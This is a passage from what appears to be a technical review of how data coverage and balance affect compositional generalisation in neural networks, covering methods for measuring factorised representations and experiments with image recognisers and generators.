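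Whittington and colleagues corrected their paper after a reader found an error in one proof, and the theorem now covers only linear codes. Their counterexample is a non-linear code in which every neuron mixes two independent properties, and it uses half the energy of the best linear code. A non-linear code with separate neurons can use equally little energy, so saving energy doesn't by itself favour separation in non-linear networks, and the evidence for separation there comes from experiments. *Convex Efficient Coding* (Dorrell, Latham and Whittington, 2026) extends the theory to some non-linear networks by optimising the similarities between neural responses instead of the responses themselves.

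### Skewed data for image generators

Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Skews in the Phenomenon Space Hinder Generalization in Text-to-Image Generation*, tested what uneven data does to performance. They trained networks to draw one icon above another from a caption, using between 30 and 90 icons, and tested them on unseen arrangements. They described each training set with two measures:

- Completeness is the share of icons that occur in a given position, averaged over the positions. It is 1 if every icon occurs both on top and at the bottom.
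- Balance is the entropy of an icon's positions, divided by its maximum and averaged over the icons. An icon that is on top half the time scores 1, and one that is on top 90% of the time scores 0.47.

Neither completeness nor balance measures how many pairs of icons occur. If the top icon and the bottom icon are treated as the two properties, an icon that never occurs on top is a missing value, so an incomplete training set breaks the rule that every value in the test must appear in training. This would explain why networks trained on incomplete sets never reached full accuracy, and why adding icons helped little. Imbalance did the most harm when there were few icons, and adding more largely removed that harm. Complete and balanced sets led to perfect accuracy on unseen arrangements at every number of icons, even though Chang and colleagues had deliberately chosen sets that covered few of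 the possible arrangements. This is strong evidence that networks don't need to see nearly all combinations in training, at least for this task.

The results were less clear for photographs of 15 objects side by side. When every object appeared on both sides and coverage was between 44% and 49%, accuracy on unseen arrangements was 10% at a balance of 0.73, 29% at 0.88 and 49% at 1. Imbalance greatly reduced accuracy here even though no value was missing. But training on three sets in which some objects never appeared on one side gave between 19% and 26%, better than the least balanced complete set, so completeness alone was little help. The collection had only 308 pictures, and these networks may have seen too few examples of the rarer positions.

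### What "close to uniform" adds

Full support guarantees that the data contains evidence about every combination. Near-uniform frequencies also ensure that no combination is so rare that a network can get it wrong with almost no effect on its total loss. How much this helps depends on the number of pictures, the length of training and the penalty for errors. A rare combination with 5,000 pictures is a different case from one with five, even if both make up 1% of their datasets. These experiments don't indicate that networks need any particular level of evenness, and the theory of specialised neurons requires only full support. The strong coverage hypothesis's requirement of even frequencies is therefore too strong as a general rule, though unevenness clearly does harm in some settings.

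An experimenter can measure that harm separately from the harm of missing cells by comparing three training sets of the same size: an even grid, a full grid with uneven pairings, and a grid with missing cells and the same mutual information as the uneven one. In each set, all colours should be equally common, and so should all shapes. The test should contain every combination equally often. *When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (2026) takes a similar approach with image generators, independently varying dataset size, the imbalance between values and the number of held-out combinations.

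## Measuring whether a representation is factorised

After training a network, the experimenter picks a layer, shows the network pictures of every combination of colour and shape, and records the layer's activations. Each combination should appear equally often, including those missing from training. Otherwise colour and shape are correlated in the measurements, and a test for one can succeed by detecting the other. In 2025, Uselis and colleagues measured their networks on 100 pictures of each combination.

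Two of Thorpe's codes, reduced to two colours and two shapes, illustrate what each measurement can detect. The first is the semi-local code, with neurons for red, blue, square and circle, in that order. The second is the local code, or pair code.

| | One neuron per value | One neuron per pair |
|---|---|---|
| Red square | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| Red circle | (1, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0, 0) |
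| Blue square | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0) |
| Blue circle | (0, 1, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 1) |

### Linear probes

A linear probe tests whether colour can be read from the layer at all. It gives each colour a score and picks the highest:

score(colour) = w(colour) · activations + b(colour)

The experimenter fits the weights w and constants b on some of the pictures and tests the probe on the others.

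A probe for "red" trained on every cell of the pair code is always right, because it can add the first two neurons' activations and subtract the last two. Yet by Olah's argument, the code has no red feature. A high score therefore shows only that a weighted sum can recover the colour, not how the network encodes it. Uselis and colleagues (2026) drew three-dimensional codes in which probes for both properties are right on every cell, but a sum of parts explains as little as 32% of the variation. This is possible because each cell's activations can change considerably before a probe gets them wrong.

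Probes should come first, because a representation that contains no information about shape passes some of the later tests. If squares and circles of the same colour produce identical activations, the representation is perfectly additive, with a shape component of zero. Lindsey and Issa (2024) call this invariance in *Factorized visual representations in the primate visual system and deep neural networks*, and distinguish it from factorisation, where the network represents both properties in separate directions. In their comparison of many vision networks, training increased the factorisation of an object's pose and the camera's viewpoint, but tended to reduce invariance to them.

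Another useful test is to train a probe to separate red squares and blue circles from the other two combinations. This is the "exclusive or" problem, which a weighted sum can solve easily on the pair code but can't solve on the code with one neuron per value. Success is evidence that the code isn't purely additive, though in a layer with many dimensions even a slight departure from additivity may be enough for the probe to succeed.

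### Probes tested on held-out combinations

A harder test is to train the colour probe only on squares and test it on circles. On the code with one neuron per value, the probe learns to subtract the blue neuron from the red one, which also works for circles. On the pair code, it learns to subtract the blue-square neuron from the red-square one. Both neurons are inactive for circles, so the probe gives red and blue circles the same score and does no better than chance. As with the red star earlier, training on more shapes doesn't help if circles are still left out.

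Neuroscientists test a decoder on conditions it wasn't trained on and call its accuracy cross-condition generalisation performance. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* (Fascianelli, Battista and colleagues, 2024) explains this measure with red and blue triangles and circles, then applies it to about 200 prefrontal neurons from each of two monkeys. A cue told the monkeys either to repeat their previous choice between two targets or to switch. Both monkeys did equally well, and an ordinary decoder, trained on all conditions, could read the rule from either one's neurons while the cue was on the screen. When tested on conditions left out of training, the decoder succeeded for the second monkey but was at chance for the first.

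With artificial networks, the experimenter has to track whether the held-out cells were left out of only the probe's training data or the network's as well. If only the probe was trained without them, the test measures how the network arranges combinations it was trained on. The network may arrange new combinations differently, so the test is worth repeating with cells left out of both sets of training data.

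A probe can score perfectly on held-out cells even if the code isn't additive, because it only has to put each picture on the right side of a boundary. Suppose the activations of red squares and red circles start at the same position, and changing red to blue shifts squares by 1 unit and circles by 1.8 units in the same direction. A probe trained on squares puts its boundary 0.5 units from the starting position, and one trained on circles puts it 0.9 units away. Both boundaries separate red from blue for either shape, even though the size of the shift depends on the shape.

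### The interaction term and additive fit

The interaction term measures that dependence directly:

interaction = red square − red circle − blue square + blue circle

Here each name stands for the average activations in that cell. Setting the term to zero gives the earlier formula for predicting a blue circle from the other three cells, so it is zero for any additive code. For the code with one neuron per value:

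(1, 0, 1, 0) − (1, 0, 0, 1) − (0, 1, 1, 0) + (0, 1, 0, 1) = (0, 0, 0, 0)

The result for the pair code is (1, −1, −1, 1). A larger grid has one such term for every choice of two colours and two shapes, and the code is additive if all these terms are zero.

The additive fit, R², condenses these terms into one number. The experimenter first estimates the parts by averaging:

part(red) = average over red objects − overall average

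The other parts follow in the same way. The predicted activation for a red square is then the overall average + part(red) + part(square), and

R² = 1 − (squared distances from the predictions) / (squared distances from the overall average)

with both distances summed over the grid. Averaging works only if the grid is complete and balanced. If blue circles were missing, the average over blue objects would be the average over blue squares, and the part for blue would include some of the part for square. With an incomplete grid, the experimenter has to fit all the parts together by least squares.

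The code with one neuron per value scores 1. For the pair code, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The overall average is (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼).
2. Red objects average (½, ½, 0, 0), so the part for red is (¼, ¼, −¼, −¼). In the same way, the part for square is (¼, −¼, ¼, −¼).
3. The prediction for a red square is the sum of these three vectors, (¾, ¼, ¼, −¼). The actual activations are (1, 0, 0, 0).
4. The squared distance between the two is 4 × 1/16 = ¼. The squared distance from the actual activations to the overall average is 9/16 + 3 × 1/16 = ¾.
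5. The other three cells give the same distances, so R² = 1 − ¼ ÷ ¾ = 2/3.

A code with no separate parts for colour and shape thus gets two thirds of the maximum score. The reason is that a two-by-two grid has few cells for the parts to explain. On an n-by-n grid, the pair code spreads its variation evenly over n² − 1 dimensions, and the additive parts can account for 2(n − 1) of them:

R² = 2(n − 1) / (n² − 1) = 2 / (n + 1)

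On an n-by-n grid, a code that gives each cell a random vector has an average R² of 2/(n + 1), which is 0.40 for n = 4, 0.18 for n = 10 and 0.02 for n = 100. An R² of 0.6 is therefore below this baseline on a two-by-two grid, where the baseline is 0.67, but well above it on a 10-by-10 grid. R² values from grids of different sizes aren't comparable without the baseline.

A high R² can also come almost entirely from one property. In another example by Uselis and colleagues (2026), the activations contain no information about the second property, yet R² is 0.991 because the first accounts for nearly all the variation. Whitening, which rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, lowers R² to 0.564. Another safeguard is to report separately the shares of the variation due to colour, shape and interaction. The second property's share would be close to zero in this example,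 whereas each share is a third in the two-by-two pair code.

### Nuisance variation

R² can also be low for a perfectly factorised code. Pictures of red squares differ in position, lighting and background, and a network may represent these too. If the experimenter calculates R² over individual pictures, this variation counts as error. If the variation is as large as that due to colour and shape, a perfectly additive code has an R² of only 0.5.

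The problem is worst for networks pretrained on varied images, which are likely to represent much more than the two properties being tested. For this reason, Uselis and colleagues in 2025 reported R² only for the networks they had trained from scratch. One remedy is to average the activations in each cell before calculating R². If each cell has 100 pictures and the nuisance variation is independent between them, averaging reduces its variance to a hundredth and raises the score in the example from 0.5 to about 0.99. However, averaging also hides any dependence of the colour part on position or lighting. Uselis and colleagues later used projected R² instead, which keeps only the directions that the probes read.

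### Orthogonality

A code with an R² of 1 can still fail the probe test on held-out combinations. The simplest probe, trained on red and blue squares, measures how far the activations lie along the line from blue to red. Changing the shape to a circle leaves this measurement unchanged only if the step from square to circle is at right angles to the step from blue to red. If the shape step is instead twice as long as the colour step and at 60° to it, changing a square to a circle shifts the measurement towards red by the full distance between blue and red, so the probe labels every circle red.

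Lindsey and Issa simulated noisy data with two binary properties. Classifiers trained on few samples did worse when the directions for the two properties were less orthogonal, even though a linear boundary could still separate the values.

The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between parts, averaged over every pairing of a colour and a shape:

overlap = average of |cos(part(colour), part(shape))|

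A value of zero means that the properties use orthogonal directions. The experimenter has to subtract the overall average first, as above, because adding a vector to every colour part and subtracting it from every shape part changes the angles between them but not the activations that the parts predict. The experimenter should also take the absolute value of each cosine before averaging. With two colours, the part for blue is exactly the opposite of the part for red, so positive and negative cosines cancel and their average is zero whatever the angle. The formula in the 2025 paper by Uselis and colleagues averages the cosines with their signs, but their 2026 paper takes absolute values.

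Low overlap between the colour and shape parts is weak evidence of factorisation by itself. In the two-by-two pair code, which gives each combination its own unit, the parts for red and square are (¼, ¼, −¼, −¼) and (¼, −¼, ¼, −¼), which are exactly orthogonal. Vectors in high-dimensional spaces can also be nearly orthogonal by chance. Two random vectors in 768 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.03. An untrained copy of the same network is a fairer baseline than random vectors, because a network's activations tend to share some directions even before training. Uselis and colleagues (2026) measured an average overlap of 0.32 in an untrained vision network.

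Lindsey and Issa use a broader measure, the share of the variation caused by one property that falls outside the main directions of variation for the others. This measure doesn't require the shift from square to circle to be the same for every colour, so a representation can be factorised by their definition without being additive. Their scores therefore aren't a substitute for R².

### Counting dimensions

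The number of dimensions that the cell averages occupy gives another test, which doesn't require estimating the parts. Colour parts sum to zero, so n colours need at most n − 1 dimensions, and the same goes for shapes. For four shapes and eight colours:

- factorised: (4 − 1) + (8 − 1) = 10 dimensions
- joint: 4 × 8 − 1 = 31 dimensions

The remaining 21 dimensions can represent only interactions between shape and colour. The R² of the pair code on this grid is also 10/31, or 0.32. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of variation in order from greatest to least, shows how many of these dimensions a network uses.

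If the averages are exact, a count above 10 rules out a purely additive code. A count of 10 or fewer is less conclusive, because it may reflect a shortage of neurons. Thorpe's dense code for the four-by-four grid has only four neurons, so it occupies at most four dimensions, whereas an additive code can use up to six. Additive codes can also use fewer dimensions, especially for properties with a natural order. Uselis and colleagues (2026) found that a single dimension in one pretrained network captured at least 95% of the variation among the parts for six sizes. They also proved that two dimensions can be enough for probes to identify two properties perfectly, however many values each has.

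Real activations contain noise, so experimenters usually count the dimensions needed to explain some share of the variance, often 95%. For the five hidden processes that Shai and colleagues studied, this cut-off lowers the joint prediction from 242 dimensions to 135 but leaves the factored prediction at 10. Their untrained network needed about 100 dimensions, so a high count can simply mean that the network hasn't learned much yet.

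A representation can have many dimensions and still be largely factorised. *The Geometry of Abstraction in the Hippocampus and Prefrontal Cortex* (Bernardi, Benna and colleagues, 2020) reports representations in both brain areas that were high-dimensional yet had a format that supports generalisation. On the grid of four shapes and eight colours, interactions between shape and colour could occupy all 21 of their dimensions while accounting for only 5% of the variation. A strict count of dimensions would then give 31, although R² would be 0.95.

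### Swapping one part

All these measurements describe the activations in one layer, not how the rest of the network uses them. A layer could contain both codes, with the value neurons three times as active as the pair neurons. R² would be 0.97, the parts would be orthogonal, and a colour probe trained on squares would work on circles. But if the next layer gave the value neurons a weight of zero, the network's answers would depend entirely on the pair neurons. To find out which code the network uses, the experimenter has to change the activations and see whether the answer changes.

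The natural intervention is to replace one part and leave the other alone:

new activations = activations(red square) − part(red) + part(blue)

The experimenter puts the new activations back into the layer and runs the rest of the network. If the network uses separate parts, it should now answer "blue" and still answer "square". In the code with one neuron per value, the swap turns (1, 0, 1, 0) into (0, 1, 1, 0), the activations for a blue square. In the layer with both codes, swapping the activations of the red and blue value neurons has no effect, which shows that the network ignores them.

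A successful swap isn't proof of a factorised code either. On a 10-by-10 pair code, which has a separate neuron for every pair, the same formula lowers the red-square neuron from 1 to 0.9, sets the other nine red neurons to −0.1 and raises all ten blue neurons to 0.1. If the next layer takes a weighted sum for each colour and shape, the red neurons add up to 0 and the blue ones to 1, so the network outputs "blue". The neurons for squares still add up to 1, so it also outputs "square" and the swap succeeds. If the next layer instead responds only to neurons above 0.5, it detects a red square and the swap fails.

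Swaps are therefore more informative in a layer with several non-linear steps after it. The experimenter can also compare the later layers' activations with those for a real blue square, which is a stricter test than checking the final answer. As controls, the experimenter can add a random vector of the same length and, separately, replace the red part with one estimated from other red objects. Neither should change the answer. If the main swap fails, the network may have a second copy of the colour elsewhere, or the new activations may be unlike any it normally produces.

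Changing recorded data is a weaker intervention. Lindsey and Issa rotated recordings from two visual areas of the monkey brain so that differences between objects overlapped more with differences in pose and background. The rotation left average firing rates and the amount of variation unchanged, but a decoder became much worse at identifying the objects. This is good evidence that separate directions help a decoder. But the monkey never had to act on the rotated activity, so the experiment doesn't establish that the brain uses those directions.

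Behaviour can also provide indirect evidence. After finding the difference in their two monkeys' neurons, Fascianelli and colleagues went back to the reaction times and found that they differed in a matching way. That makes it more plausible that the monkeys used the structure the decoders had found, but it is still a correlation in only two animals. In their main experiments, Shai and colleagues also measure the geometry of activations without changing them, though they point out that orthogonal parts should make it possible to alter one behaviour without disturbing others.

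## Training image recognisers at different levels of coverage

An image recogniser names the properties of a picture, so experimenters can test it directly on combinations left out of training. Madan, Henry and colleagues (*When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*, 2020) trained recognisers to name both an object's category and the angle of view, and varied how many combinations of the two appeared in training. Networks that shared layers between the two tasks did better on familiar combinations, but using a separate network for each task worked much better on new ones. Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (*Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, 2021) found that many common design features weren't enough to make networks generalise to new combinations.

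In 2025, Uselis and colleagues varied coverage much more systematically and measured additivity in the same networks. They found that factorised features emerge only above 75% coverage, which is the strongest published support for the coverage hypothesis.

### Datasets and checkpoint selection

Their main experiments used five datasets, each with two properties for the network to name.

| Dataset | Properties | Values of each | Partners per value at 75% coverage |
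|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Size and orientation of a heart | 6 | 5 |
| 3D Shapes | Size and colour of a rendered object | 8 | 6 |
| Coloured MNIST | Handwritten digit and its colour | 10 | 8 |
| FunnySprites | Irregular shape, and its colour or orientation | 14 | 11 |
| PUG | Animal and background | 60 | 45 |

They trained ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network, from random starting weights. Its last layer of features feeds two linear classifiers, called heads, one for each property.

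After each pass through the training data, Uselis and colleagues tested the network on the held-out combinations and kept the version that did best. This favours the networks, because someone using a recogniser in practice has no labelled pictures of the missing combinations with which to choose a version. In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) estimated the advantage at about 9 percentage points in their own networks. Uselis and colleagues chose this method so that stopping training at the wrong time couldn't explain a failure.

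They also average accuracy over the two properties, which can hide a failure on one of them. An average of 66% on coloured digits could come from 100% on colour and 32% on digits.

### Results on a three-by-three grid

When each property has three values and each value is paired with two values of the other property, training includes six of the nine combinations. The networks were almost always right on those six, but accuracy on the other three fell by 27–95%. Accuracy on digits, for example, fell by about 78%. These figures must be for the harder property in each dataset, because accuracy on the easier one fell by only 3–17%.

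A drop of 95% leaves accuracy far below the one third expected from guessing. The network probably uses one property as evidence about the other. If red objects in training are always squares or circles, the network can learn that red things are never triangles, and so rule out the correct answer for a red triangle. On this grid, colour provides 0.58 of the 1.58 bits needed to identify the shape. With ten values of each property and nine partners per value, it provides only 0.15 of 3.32 bits, so a network gains much less by learning which shape to rule out. Accuracy rose when Uselis and colleagues increased the number of values while holding out one partner per value, although coverage rose too.

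They then tested whether more pictures of the same combinations would help. With four times as many, the drop was still 60–80%. This test is weak because, with only one partner per value, no number of extra pictures can separate the two properties. A better test used photographs of real objects on a robot arm, with two partners per value, and again extra pictures didn't help. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) reports that in image generators, too, the number of distinct combinations matters more than the number of pictures.

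### Three phases of feature learning

Next, Uselis and colleagues kept each grid at full size and increased the number of partners. They trained linear probes on all combinations to test whether the features contained each property, and calculated the additive fit, R². They describe three phases.

| Coverage | Accuracy of probes | Additive structure | Accuracy on held-out combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
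| Under 10% | Below 80% | Little | About chance |
| 25–75% | 100% | Emerging | 60–80% |
| Above 75% | 100% | R² above 0.8 | Above 90% on most datasets |

In the middle phase, the features contain enough information to identify both properties, but heads trained on only some combinations misclassify the others. The R² in the last phase is well above the baseline for a joint code, which is 0.03 to 0.22 on grids with 8 to 60 values.

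The table follows the paper's main text, which doesn't describe what happens between 10% and 25% coverage. The paper's summary of the same results starts the middle phase at 10% and says that features in that phase lack linear structure, whereas the main text says this structure is beginning to emerge. The two also differ on how close to orthogonal the colour and shape parts become above 75%, with an average cosine below 0.1 in the main text and below 0.2 in the summary. These discrepancies are small, but they are a reason not to treat 75% as a sharp threshold. The main text describes a steady rise in accuracy. On coloured digits, for example, accuracy was 66% at 40% coverage and 95% at 80%.

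The failure at the lowest coverage is unsurprising. On a 10-by-10 grid of digits and colours, 10% coverage means that each digit is paired with a single colour of its own, so the network does not need to learn digits as well as colours.

### Fraction of the grid or number of partners

Each grid's size was fixed in this analysis, so coverage and the number of partners rose together. On a 10-by-10 grid, 75% coverage means about eight partners, but eight partners on a 100-by-100 grid would be only 8% coverage.

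Results from grids of different sizes suggest that models do not need to see a fixed fraction of the combinations. In all four datasets that Uselis and colleagues compared this way, accuracy rose with the number of values, even when each value had the same number of partners. With two partners per value, going from three values to ten lowers coverage from 67% to 20%. Colour also then provides 70% of the information needed to identify shape, up from 37%. If coverage or correlation were decisive, both changes should have made the held-out combinations harder to recognise.

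The number of partners doesn't explain these results either, as accuracy changed while that number stayed the same. The total number of trained combinations, which rises from 6 to 20 in the same example, fits better, and so does the number of values. Larger grids may also help because their sizes and colours are more closely spaced, which makes interpolation easier, but this can't be the whole explanation since the trend also held for digits, which have no visual order. Accuracy was not always high, even in larger grids. With ten digits and four partners each, it averaged only the 66% mentioned above.

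The choice of properties seems to matter at least as much as coverage. Coloured digits reached 95% with eight partners per value and 80% coverage. FunnySprites reached only 80% with 13 partners and 93coverage, although the training set had the same number of pictures. The gap remained with a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. It reached 94.5% on the same digits but only 66% on the same sprites, and 57% when trained on twice as many pictures.

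### Adding colours when there are only three shapes

A grid with many more colours than shapes helps to separate these explanations, because each shape can be paired with many colours but each colour with only a few shapes. Del Río, Raymond-Sáez and colleagues (2025), in *Data Distributional Properties As Inductive Bias for Systematic Generalization*, trained a transformer on pictures of 3 to 10 rendered blocks. The network had to fill in missing words in a text description of each picture. In training, spheres appeared in every colour, but cubes and cylinders each appeared in only some.

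With eight colours, the network's accuracy at naming shapes fell by 99% when cubes and cylinders appeared in colours they had lacked during training, while its accuracy at naming colours fell by 44%. Del Río and colleagues suggest that colour is easier because the network can identify it from a single patch of the image, whereas shape requires several. Training on more pictures slightly reduced shape accuracy on held-out combinations.

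Increasing the number of colours to 216 raised that accuracy by as much as 89 points. Networks trained on 216 colours did far better than those trained on eight, even with only a quarter as many pictures. A colour never shown on cubes in training could appear only on spheres and cylinders, so good performance doesn't require every colour to appear on many shapes. It may be enough for each shape to appear in many colours.

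However, the extra colours also made the test easier in another way. The 216 colours combine six levels each of red, green and blue, so a cube in a new colour may look very similar to one from training. The network could then succeed by interpolating between familiar colours, without separating shape from colour in general.

Two other changes to the data had smaller effects:

- Limiting each picture to three colours, which del Río and colleagues call burstiness, raised shape accuracy on held-out combinations by up to 14.8 points. It lowered colour accuracy by up to 14.3 points.
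- Randomly shifting the hues in each picture raised shape accuracy by up to 15 points without a similar cost to colour. A large shift can give cubes a colour they otherwise lacked, so part of this gain may come from filling in missing combinations.

They also varied how many colours cubes and cylinders shared while keeping the total number of colours fixed. The more colours the shapes shared, the less colour predicted shape, and the better the network did on held-out combinations (the correlation between accuracy and the mutual information of colour and shape was −0.79). This supports the weak form of the coverage hypothesis, since sharing more colours means covering more of the grid. But at similar levels of mutual information, networks trained on more colours still did better.

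A simple shortage of capacity doesn't explain why extra colours help. Under that explanation, the network can't memorise every pairing, so it has to store shape and colour separately. Del Río and colleagues tested this by shrinking the network trained on eight colours, which made it worse on both familiar and held-out combinations. Enlarging the network trained on 216 colours improved both.

The largest grids in Berlot-Attwell and colleagues' main comparison always involved colour. To address this weakness, they ran a control that used only shape and colour, and trained on 4, 8, 16 or 24 combinations. The gap between familiar and held-out pairs was again larger with fewer combinations. But four combinations can't include all eight colours, so the number of values changed along with the number of pairings. The gaps were also much smaller than the drops in the other two studies. A likely reason,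 besides high coverage, is that their networks received objects from a pretrained detector, which may already have represented shape and colour in a structured way.

### High coverage with poor accuracy

The evaluation by Camposampiero and colleagues, who trained more than 5,000 networks, gives the clearest evidence that 75% coverage isn't enough. In one part, each network learned to name two properties, with about 90% of their combinations in training. The score was exact match, which requires both answers to be right. An exact match of 41% means an average accuracy of at most 71%, reached if the network never gets both properties wrong at once. The table gives this upper limit for ResNet-50, for comparison with the averages above.

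| Dataset | Exact match, ResNet-50 | Highest possible average accuracy | Exact match, separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 11% | 55% | 84% |
| I-RAVEN (simple drawn shapes) | 35% | 67% | 100% |
| MPI3D (photographs) | 41% | 71% | 65% |
| Cars3D (rendered cars) | 57% | 79% | 73% |
| 3D Shapes | 76% | 88% | 97% |

ResNet-50 scored at least 96% on familiar combinations in every dataset. The upper limits for new combinations were all below 90%, although coverage was well above 75%. Choosing checkpoints on the test set would raise the scores, but not enough to close most of the gap between familiar and new combinations.

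Part of the difference probably comes from where the missing cells are. When each value has nine partners in the 10-by-10 grid used by Uselis and colleagues, one diagonal is missing, so every missing cell has trained neighbours on either side. Camposampiero and colleagues removed a block from a corner of the grid. For ordered properties such as size, this resembles the harder test by Montero and colleagues, which left out a range of combinations.

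In another part of the study, the networks named three or more properties, and training always included about 60% of the data. Camposampiero and colleagues varied how many property values each test picture was guaranteed to share with some training picture. On dSprites and 3D Shapes, most networks were almost perfect when at least two shared values were guaranteed but struggled when only one was, even though the amount of training data and the number of combinations stayed the same. At 60% coverage, a network can therefore succeed or fail depending on which combinations are missing. The failures occurred when test pictures contained pairs of values that had never occurred together in training, rather than new arrangements of familiar pairs.

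Shape and size were a particularly difficult pair in every dataset that included both. The dSprites grid has three shapes and six sizes, so holding out 10% removes only about two of its 18 combinations. Yet 16 of the 18 networks with shared layers scored below 1% on the missing combinations. Longer training didn't help on the three datasets where the researchers tried it, even with up to 240 times as many training steps. The researchers suggest that shape and size may be intrinsically harder to separate because they interact in the image. Changing an object's size alters the outline that the network has to recognise, whereas changing its colour does not. A coverage threshold measured on shape and colour may therefore not apply to shape and size.

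### Whether additivity causes accuracy

In the experiments by Uselis and colleagues, additivity and accuracy on held-out combinations rose together. Del Río and colleagues found a correlation of 0.73 between accuracy and parallelism, a measure of whether changing a cube into a cylinder moves the activations in the same direction whatever the colour. More varied training data could independently increase both accuracy and additivity, so neither result shows that additive features cause better accuracy. The parallelism scores were only about 0.3 to 0.55, where 1 means exactly parallel, so a network can evidently do well without being close to perfectly additive.

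The relationship between R² and accuracy in these experiments is also partly a result of how Uselis and colleagues calculated R². They calculated it over all combinations, including the held-out ones, using the features that feed the linear heads. If a network mistakes red triangles for red squares, its features for the two are probably close together, which both lowers R² and produces the wrong label.

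A fairer test would involve measuring additivity on the trained combinations alone and checking whether it predicts accuracy on the others. With only two partners per value, this test has almost no power. A grid with ten values per attribute then has 20 trained cells, and the additive formula has 19 adjustable vectors, so nearly any code looks additive. With five partners, there are 50 trained cells and still only 19 adjustable vectors, so a good fit is informative.

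Changing the network while keeping the training combinations the same gives better causal evidence. When Camposampiero and colleagues gave each property its own network, exact match was on average about 21 points higher than with the best architecture with shared layers. Because separate networks are large, the researchers also tried separating only the first layer. The later layers used the same weights for every property but processed each property's signals separately. This design added only 6–16% to the parameter count but raised exact match by an average of 23 points over an ordinary ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50.

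Keeping the processing of different properties apart therefore improves performance at a given coverage, and a network's failure on sparse data is partly a result of its architecture. But these experiments don't isolate additivity, because each property's part of the network still receives the whole image, so the part that names shapes can use colour as evidence. An experimenter could test additivity more directly by training two groups of otherwise identical networks on the same combinations and penalising the interaction term in one group. Calculating that term requires all four combinations of two colours and two shapes. The diagonal design therefore needs at least three partners per value, because with two partners no two colours share two shapes.

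## Training image generators at different levels of coverage

An image generator's mistakes are more informative than a recogniser's because the generator has to draw a combination missing from its training data, while a recogniser only has to name the parts. When asked for a red triangle, a generator trained without any may draw a red square, a blue triangle, a shapeless red patch or two overlapping objects, and each mistake suggests a different fault.

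### Autoencoders with separated codes

In a variational autoencoder, the encoder turns a picture into latents and the decoder rebuilds the picture from them. If one latent tracks shape and another tracks position, the decoder should be able to draw a square on the right even if training included squares only on the left. *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation* (Montero, Ludwig and colleagues, 2021) tested this with autoencoders whose latents ranged from badly mixed to well separated.

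These networks passed the easy test, in which training lacked one of 243 combinations, made by dividing each of five properties of simple drawn shapes into three ranges. They failed the hard test, in which training lacked every square in the right half of the picture. Squares were one of three shapes, so training still covered about 83% of the combinations. The networks also failed on coloured objects in rendered rooms when training lacked one shape in half of the object colours.

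The degree of separation affected how a network failed, but not whether it did. Networks with mixed latents tended to draw a blob in the right place, while those with well-separated latents drew the most similar shape they had seen there. Montero and colleagues also removed the encoder and gave the decoder perfectly separated inputs, the true value of every property, but it still couldn't draw the missing range.

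Rebuilding a picture may do little to make a network combine properties, so the researchers also tried a task that required it. The network received two pictures and had to copy one property, such as shape, from the second to the first. Its latents separated the properties well, but its error was 50 on trained combinations and 346 on the range left out of training.

In 2022, Montero and colleagues examined the latents and found that the encoder fails as well as the decoder. It tended to place pictures from the missing range among the latents of familiar combinations. When they trained encoders alone to output the true property values, these made the same kind of error.

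Tonnaer's thesis chapter *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with LSBD Representations* reports a milder failure. It tests autoencoders designed so that a given change, such as a rotation, always transforms the latents in the same way. These autoencoders showed no clear advantage over older methods on held-out combinations, but their encoders often placed those combinations roughly where they belonged in the latent space, even when the decoders reconstructed them poorly. Tonnaer sees some promise that such networks can represent unseen combinations if training covers enough of the grid.

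The two findings may differ because of whether the pictures vary in shape. When Montero and colleagues used only circles and left those in the middle of the picture out of training, the encoder still placed the missing circles correctly. It failed when the object could be a triangle or a square and only the squares were missing from the middle. Tonnaer's clearest example of a well-organised encoder comes from pictures that all show an arrow.

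Montero and colleagues suggest that shape is difficult because it affects the same pixels as the property it is combined with. Floor colour and wall colour affect different pixels, so a network can learn each separately, and their autoencoders drew unseen pairings of the two. That test left out fewer combinations than the hard one, but the networks also succeeded with unseen pairings of object shape and background colour in another dataset. By this account, an object's shape and its own colour should be difficult to combine, but the diffusion models tested later had much less trouble with that pair.

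### Separated inputs that later layers mix again

If a decoder fails with perfectly separated inputs, the separation must break down somewhere inside it. Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, measured this layer by layer. (The paper is a later version of *Compositional Generalization Requires More Than Disentangled Representations*, so the two are not independent evidence.)

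One network had to draw a blurred dot at a given position. One group of neurons received the horizontal coordinate x and another received the vertical coordinate y. Training included every value of x and every value of y, but no dots in a square block in the middle of the picture. When asked for a dot in that block, the network drew several dots, each with either the right x or the right y. Its output was close to the sum of two blends, one of training pictures with the requested x and one of training pictures with the requested y. If red triangles were left out of training, the equivalent would be a blend of familiar red objects laid over a blend of familiar triangles.

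To find where the separation is lost, Liang and colleagues measured how the activations in each layer move when x or y changes slightly:

separation = 1 − |overlap of the two movements| / (squared length of the x movement + squared length of the y movement)

The score is 1 if the movements are at right angles and 0.5 if they are identical. The score fell gradually with depth. The layers distorted the representation most in the missing block, where no training picture constrained it.

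One of two changes that made the network succeed was to give each value of x and each value of y its own map the size of the picture, and to penalise complicated maps. The maps came to resemble stripes, vertical for x and horizontal for y, and the network drew dots correctly in the missing block, even when the block was in a corner with no trained positions on the far side. The penalty was essential, because without it the same architecture had the lowest error on familiar positions but the highest on missing ones.

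Liang and colleagues also changed the training data by adding pictures of single stripes, each showing one value of x or y. A network trained only on stripes drew a cross at the requested position, although it had never seen two stripes together. When the training data also included some pictures of dots, the network learned to draw a dot where the stripes meet.

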